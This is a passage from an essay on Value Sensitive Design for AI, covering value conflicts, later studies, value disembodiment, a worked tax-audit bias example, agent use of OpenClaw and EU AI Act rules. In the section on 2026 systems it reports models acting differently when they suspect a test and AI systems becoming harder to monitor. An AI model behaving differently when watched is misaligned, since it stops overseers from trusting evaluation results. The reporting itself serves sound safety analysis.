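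Sometimes no design will satisfy every constraint. If the constraints are strict, the team should not build the system, an outcome that VSD allows. If the team relaxes a constraint instead, it needs a rule for choosing which one, but Umbrello and van de Poel say that the seven principles are not in order of rank. Giving respected values priority over promoted ones is an improvement, but it does not help when two respected values conflict.

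### Goals that almost any product can claim

The Development Goals have the opposite weakness, because they may exclude too little. Corona-Datenspende supports the goal of good health, but a company selling an ordinary fitness tracker could claim that too. There are seventeen goals, so most companies could claim to support at least one.

Umbrello and van de Poel foresee part of this problem. They describe ethical white-washing as using worthy goals to legitimize AI that violates basic ethical principles, and they think it is already visible on some large companies' websites. They reply that a design must pass both tiers, so a company that cites good health as its goal must still meet the constraints on privacy and fairness.

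This answers the objection for harmful products but not for useless ones. An app can protect its users' data perfectly, cite the goal of good health and improve nobody's health. The authors' first principle suggests stating the promised benefit in a form that a test could refute. For the fever map, the institute could have stated in advance how many days before the official case counts it expected to detect an outbreak. The Development Goals would then contribute little, but they would still require the designer to name a testable benefit.

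### Later uses

In *Value Sensitive Design to Achieve the UN SDGs with AI*, Umbrello and four colleagues apply the scheme to PHAROS 2.0, a robot that watches older people exercise at home, recognizes the exercises with neural networks, recommends new ones and reports to medical staff. They start from CCVSD but argue that its four care values neglect privacy and do not explicitly include explicability. Adding privacy seems justified because the robot's databases hold health records.

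Their treatment of context is less convincing. They suggest that in the home, privacy and safety may matter more than human contact, because patient and caregiver already trust each other. But the robot replaces a visiting instructor, who may be one of the few people a lonely patient sees. Their analysis is conceptual, and they did not ask any patients.

In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) asked users about chatbot system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot and that take precedence over the user's requests. They sorted 1,309 system prompts into seven topics, such as the chatbot's role, tone and safety rules, and then surveyed 109 people. Participants rated the importance of the thirteen VSD values for system prompts on a five-point scale. For individual topics, they also divided 100 points among seven benefits and another 100 among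 seven risks, which the researchers had adapted from the AI4SG principles.

Privacy had the highest average rating of the values, at 4.72, followed by freedom from bias. Even the lowest average was 3.32, so it is hard to tell from the ratings alone what users would give up. Users also divided points among the benefits, which forced them to choose. An even split would have given each benefit about 14 points. Reducing bias received 16.4 and safeguards against misuse 16.1, while systematic evaluation, the plain-language version of the first principle, came last with 10.6.

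Umbrello and van de Poel consider that principle especially important for catching bias that emerges as a system learns. The users may have valued the result without thinking much about the testing needed to achieve it. If so, the survey is a reason to use a list of norms as well as ask stakeholders, since a designer who followed the users' ranking would cut back on evaluation first. Neumann and colleagues did not write a system prompt from these answers, so their study shows what users want but does not test the rest of the hierarchy.

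Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit*, also drew on the distinction between promoted and respected values. Their kit has 24 cards, 14 for values that a design enables and 10 for values that it safeguards. It also includes a library of AI capabilities and a chart for plotting tensions between values. Thirty designers watched videos of an early version and rated its usefulness at 6.47 out of 7 and their likelihood of adopting it at 5.57. Most were reluctant to leave their usual software for a separate website, and 21 objected to sliders for scoring each value, with one asking what the difference was between a 5 and a 6 on trust. The researchers then removed the sliders and moved the kit into a program that designers already use.

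Twelve designers then spent about 45 minutes each using the new version to sketch an AI product. One had planned a neighborhood news feed tailored to each resident. The tension chart made the designer ask whether residents who each see a different neighborhood still live together, and the revised concept included a feed that is the same for everyone. Eleven of the twelve specified concrete features for their values only after using the cards. Designers who came across the harm cards in the first ten minutes averaged 3.26 major revisions, compared with 1.84 for those who found them later.

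These numbers are weak evidence for the cards' effect. The researchers did not assign designers to see the harm cards early or late, and the more reflective designers may have used them sooner. The study also had no group working without the kit, and the products never got beyond sketches. The kit also changes the idea it borrows from Umbrello and van de Poel. They treat a respected value as a limit that a design either meets or fails, whereas Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues avoid the word "evaluation" and offer every card as a prompt for discussion. Discussion prompts probably suit an early sketch, but the team still has to set the limits before it builds anything.

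## Systems that learn and change after deployment

A system can meet every limit its designers set and still violate some of them a year later, especially if it keeps learning. Explaining what such a system has lost first requires knowing what it means for a technology to have a value.

### Intended, embodied and realized values

Van de Poel distinguishes three ways a value can be connected with a technology. An intended value is one the designers aimed at. An embodied value is one they aimed at and that the technology, because of its design, serves when used properly. A realized value is one that actually comes about in use.

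Designers intend a pacemaker to support patients' well-being. If a design fault makes it fail, the pacemaker does not embody that intended value. If the design is sound but a surgeon implants the device wrongly, the pacemaker embodies the value without realizing it. A bread knife can kill someone, but it does not embody killing, because nobody designed it for that.

An AI system disembodies a value, in van de Poel's sense, when it adapts itself so that it no longer serves the value under normal circumstances. This does not change what the designers intended, but using the system properly no longer promotes the value. A single bad result does not prove that this has happened. For example, a self-driving car that crashes once in highly unusual conditions may still embody safety. A car that has learned to pass too close to cyclists no longer does, even if it has not yet hit one.

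This definition covers only systems that change themselves. Suppose a tax office stops updating its fraud detection model, and many people later take several small jobs instead of one, a pattern the model wrongly flags as possible fraud. The office's decisions become less fair, much as they can when a model changes itself. Anyone monitoring the office should treat the two cases alike.

Van de Poel also counts the people and rules around a program as parts of the AI system. An office with a biased program can still treat taxpayers fairly if officials review each case and correct the errors. If the officials later approve everything the program suggests, the office loses the value of fairness even though the software has not changed.

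### Can an artifact embody a value?

Some philosophers deny that artifacts can embody values. Joseph Pitt, for example, holds that they contain none, and that anyone who disagrees should be able to identify the values empirically in the object. If he is right, a system can't lose values as it learns, because it never had any, and critics of a fraud-detection model should direct their complaints at the people who use it.

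Michael Klenk rejects both Pitt's view and the account that van de Poel developed with Peter Kroes. He objects that nobody can tell from a product what its designers intended. A manufacturer could copy a device exactly but for a different purpose, and on their account the two identical objects would embody different values. He also argues that because a product's history is fixed, the product could lose its original value but never gain a new one. Klenk instead locates an artifact's value in what it enables people to do. An assault rifle makes killing easy whether or not anyone fires it, and people have reason to oppose that. Tollon (2021), in *Artifacts and affordances*, also rejects neutrality and sides with Klenk against the appeal to designed properties.

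Van de Poel partly answers the point about history. Users who find a new way to use a product and teach it to others have in effect redesigned it, so it can gain a value that its makers never considered. The two accounts still differ over a network that becomes biased by accident. On van de Poel's account it fails to embody fairness, while Klenk could say that it embodies unfairness. Klenk's account suits an outside auditor better, because the auditor can judge the network without knowing what its designers intended. On both accounts, good intentions are not enough, and someone has to examine what the network does in normal use.

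### The tax-fraud network

Umbrello and van de Poel imagine a tax department that trains a neural network to select tax returns for extra scrutiny. The network takes inputs such as the tax owed, the exemptions claimed and any earlier suspicion of fraud. It combines them through weighted connections, which it adjusts as it learns, and outputs yes or no.

To avoid bias, the department leaves out ethnicity and its proxies, such as postal codes. This may not be enough, because the network may still behave as if it followed a discriminatory rule, even though no programmer wrote one. If it learns from the past decisions of experienced officials, it can pick up their prejudices. If it learns from which audits uncovered fraud, it can develop a bias that nobody held. Umbrello and van de Poel call such a bias emergent, because it is an unforeseen result of how the network learned, and opaque, because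 people inspecting the network may be unable to see it.

An invented example shows how learning from audits can go wrong. Groups A and B each have 10,000 taxpayers, and 5% of each group commit fraud. In the first year the department audits 1,000 returns and happens to take 600 from A and 400 from B. The audits find 30 cases in A and 20 in B. The department can use these results in different ways to plan the second year:

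| Plan | Audits of A | Audits of B | Fraud found | Innocent people audited in A | Innocent people audited in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 600 | 400 | 50 | 570 | 380 |
| Second year, in proportion to cases found | 600 | 400 | 50 | 570 | 380 |
| Second year, all to the group with more cases | 1,000 | 0 | 50 | 950 | 0 |

Under the proportional plan, the accidental skew repeats every year. An innocent person in A has a 6% chance of an audit, compared with 4% in B. Under the other plan, all audits end up in A, and fraud in B goes unpunished.

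The department finds 50 cases however it divides its audits between the groups, so a manager who watches only that number will never notice a problem. An analyst who divided cases by audits after the first year would get 5% for both groups and see that A is no more fraudulent than B. Once all the audits go to A, the analyst has no figure for B to compare.

The department could keep some audits random, but 100 of the 1,000 would be too few. Only about 50 would fall in each group, and there would be an 8% chance of finding no fraud in B. The department would need a much larger random sample or several years of results.

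Umbrello and van de Poel suggest training the network to optimize for fairness as well as catching fraud. That would make bias less likely, but the department would need the group data it left out, as with the fever map. It would also have to decide what fairness means. In the example, equal audit rates are an easy choice because the fraud rates are equal. If 6% of A and 4% of B committed fraud, equal audit rates would mean missing some of the fraud the network was built to find.

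### Monitoring and redesign

As a general remedy, Umbrello and van de Poel propose extending the prototyping phase over the system's whole life, in line with their principle of incremental deployment. The team would keep checking what the system does and redesign it when necessary.

The remedy depends on where the fault lies. If the network is sound but officials treat every selected taxpayer as guilty, the department should change how they use it. If the network has become skewed, the department has to change the design. If a harm appears that nobody considered, the team has to add a new value to its aims. Van de Poel also suggests making some of a system's internal rules unchangeable. For instance, the tax department could fix the share of random audits in the code so that the network could not learn to reduce it.

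The bias is harder to detect than this suggests, because each of the 570 innocent people audited in A knows only about their own audit, and no single complaint reveals it. Someone must have all the audit records, know each person's group, and have no interest in keeping the system as it is. Umbrello and van de Poel do not say who this should be.

They also don't specify who pays for redesign. The official who discovers the problem may have no power to retrain a network that the department bought from a company, and the company's contract may have ended. A sensible department would settle this before release. It could set aside a budget for redesign and agree to suspend the network if innocent people in one group are audited more than, say, 1.25 times as often as those in the other. In the invented example, the ratio is above this limit from the first year, at 1.5.

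People's values sometimes change while the system stays the same. Taxpayers who at first cared only that audits were accurate might later want to know why the department chose to audit them. The network still embodies the values it was designed for, but it now falls short of what taxpayers want, and if nobody can explain its choices the department may have to replace it.

Van de Poel accepts that monitoring should cover values that become important over time. But he defines values by the reasons people have to value something, so the difference between what people value and what they should value also matters for monitoring. If the public turned against a minority and wanted its members audited more often, the department should refuse. The life-cycle proposal does not explain whose judgment should prevail in that case.

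### How systems change in 2026

The imagined network changes because it learns from each round of audits. Van de Poel argues in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences* that this capacity makes AI systems harder to control and more prone to unintended consequences than older technologies. But many systems now in use are agents, which are programs built on a language model that carry out tasks with little supervision. Much of their change has other causes. Developers replace the model with a newly trained version, and users rewrite the agent's instructions, connect it to new tools, or let it build up a memory of earlier work.

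A new version of an AI system can behave differently from the last. The AI company Anthropic runs automated audits of its Claude models, looking for signs that a model thinks it is being tested and lets this affect a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic found such signs in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. A hospital that had tested a product built on the older model could not assume that its results still held for the newer one. Even for a single version, good behavior in a prototype test is weaker evidence of good behavior in use if the model acts differently when it suspects a test. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that its pre-release tests show AI systems losing some of the properties that let people monitor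 them, which is a problem for any remedy that depends on monitoring.

The best evidence on what users do with an agent comes from OpenClaw, a free program released in November 2025. It runs on the user's computer, takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp, and can edit files or contact outside services. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments about it from January 31 to April 26, 2026. They used a language model to pick out first-hand accounts and label each with the main value at stake, the part of the agent concerned, and whether the value was met. Their 21 values included all of Friedman's thirteen except courtesy, plus nine they developed for the study, such as affordability and meaningful human control. They analyzed 73,093 posts.

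Among the 44,767 posts that mentioned an outcome, the value in question was met in 54.6%. The rate was 77.3% for a group of values concerning the user's own goals and peace of mind while the agent works, but 44.4% for a group that includes privacy and security and concerns what the agent can access. The value was met in 67.7% of posts about whether the agent did the task well, but in only 29.4% of posts about the work of supervising it.

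Users changed the agent constantly. One was arranging to give it a phone number and a debit card. When it failed, people tended to try a different model or move it to another host rather than give up on it. The result may combine code from volunteers, a model from a company and access rights chosen by the user, and no designer has tested that combination. Such a system can stop protecting privacy even if the agent has not adapted itself and no professional has redesigned it.

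Life-cycle monitoring is awkward here because often only the user can monitor the whole system, and users complained about having to supervise. Ma and colleagues found that some ways of supervising were much less trouble than others. One user was content with a standing rule that the agent could send nothing without human approval. Another was annoyed that the agent kept asking permission for steps already requested, and for a third the approval box never appeared on the screen. A standing rule resembles van de Poel's unchangeable rule, except that the user who set it can remove it.

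Ma and colleagues based their percentages on posts rather than people, so one frequent poster may be counted many times. People are also more likely to mention supervision when it annoys them, which would lower the 29.4% figure. Six human coders checked a sample of 400 posts, but they could see the language model's labels, and the researchers had used the same sample to develop their categories. The study also leaves out most indirect stakeholders. Someone who receives an unwanted email from an agent has little reason to write about OpenClaw on Reddit, and may not know that an agent sent it.

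### European rules on learning systems

The EU's AI Act legally requires some life-cycle monitoring of systems it classes as high-risk. If such a system keeps learning after release, its provider, usually the developer, must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed into later inputs, as in the audit example. Providers must also collect and review data on how their systems perform in use, which the Act calls post-market monitoring.

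Amendments that entered into force on July 27, 2026 address the missing group data. The new Article 4a, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias if no other data would suffice. It gives the same permission to organizations that merely use a system and for systems that are not high-risk, especially where outputs influence later inputs. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives the example of risk-scoring tools for public permits, whose biases can exclude whole groups from a service.

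The conditions suit a single check better than continuous monitoring. The organization must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, so it would have to collect it again to see whether the bias had returned. It also must not give other parties access to the data, which seems to rule out leaving it with an independent auditor.

Most of the duties are not yet in force. According to Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, the requirements for high-risk systems apply to stand-alone systems from December 2, 2027 and to those that are part of a product from August 2, 2028. According to the law firm DLA Piper, many of these requirements were due on August 2, 2026 under the original Act, with a later date for some systems built into products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the delay as covering the first three sections of the Act's third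 chapter. Post-market monitoring is in a different chapter, and Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists it as applicable since August 2, 2026 for systems in certain regulated products. The maker of a high-risk medical robot would therefore already have to monitor it, two years before the requirements that the monitoring is meant to check take effect.

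These duties may not apply to the tax-fraud network at all. The Act's preamble says that systems that tax authorities use for administrative proceedings should not count as high-risk law enforcement systems. If the network is not high-risk on other grounds, the department may use sensitive data to look for bias, but Article 4a states that this permission does not oblige it to look.
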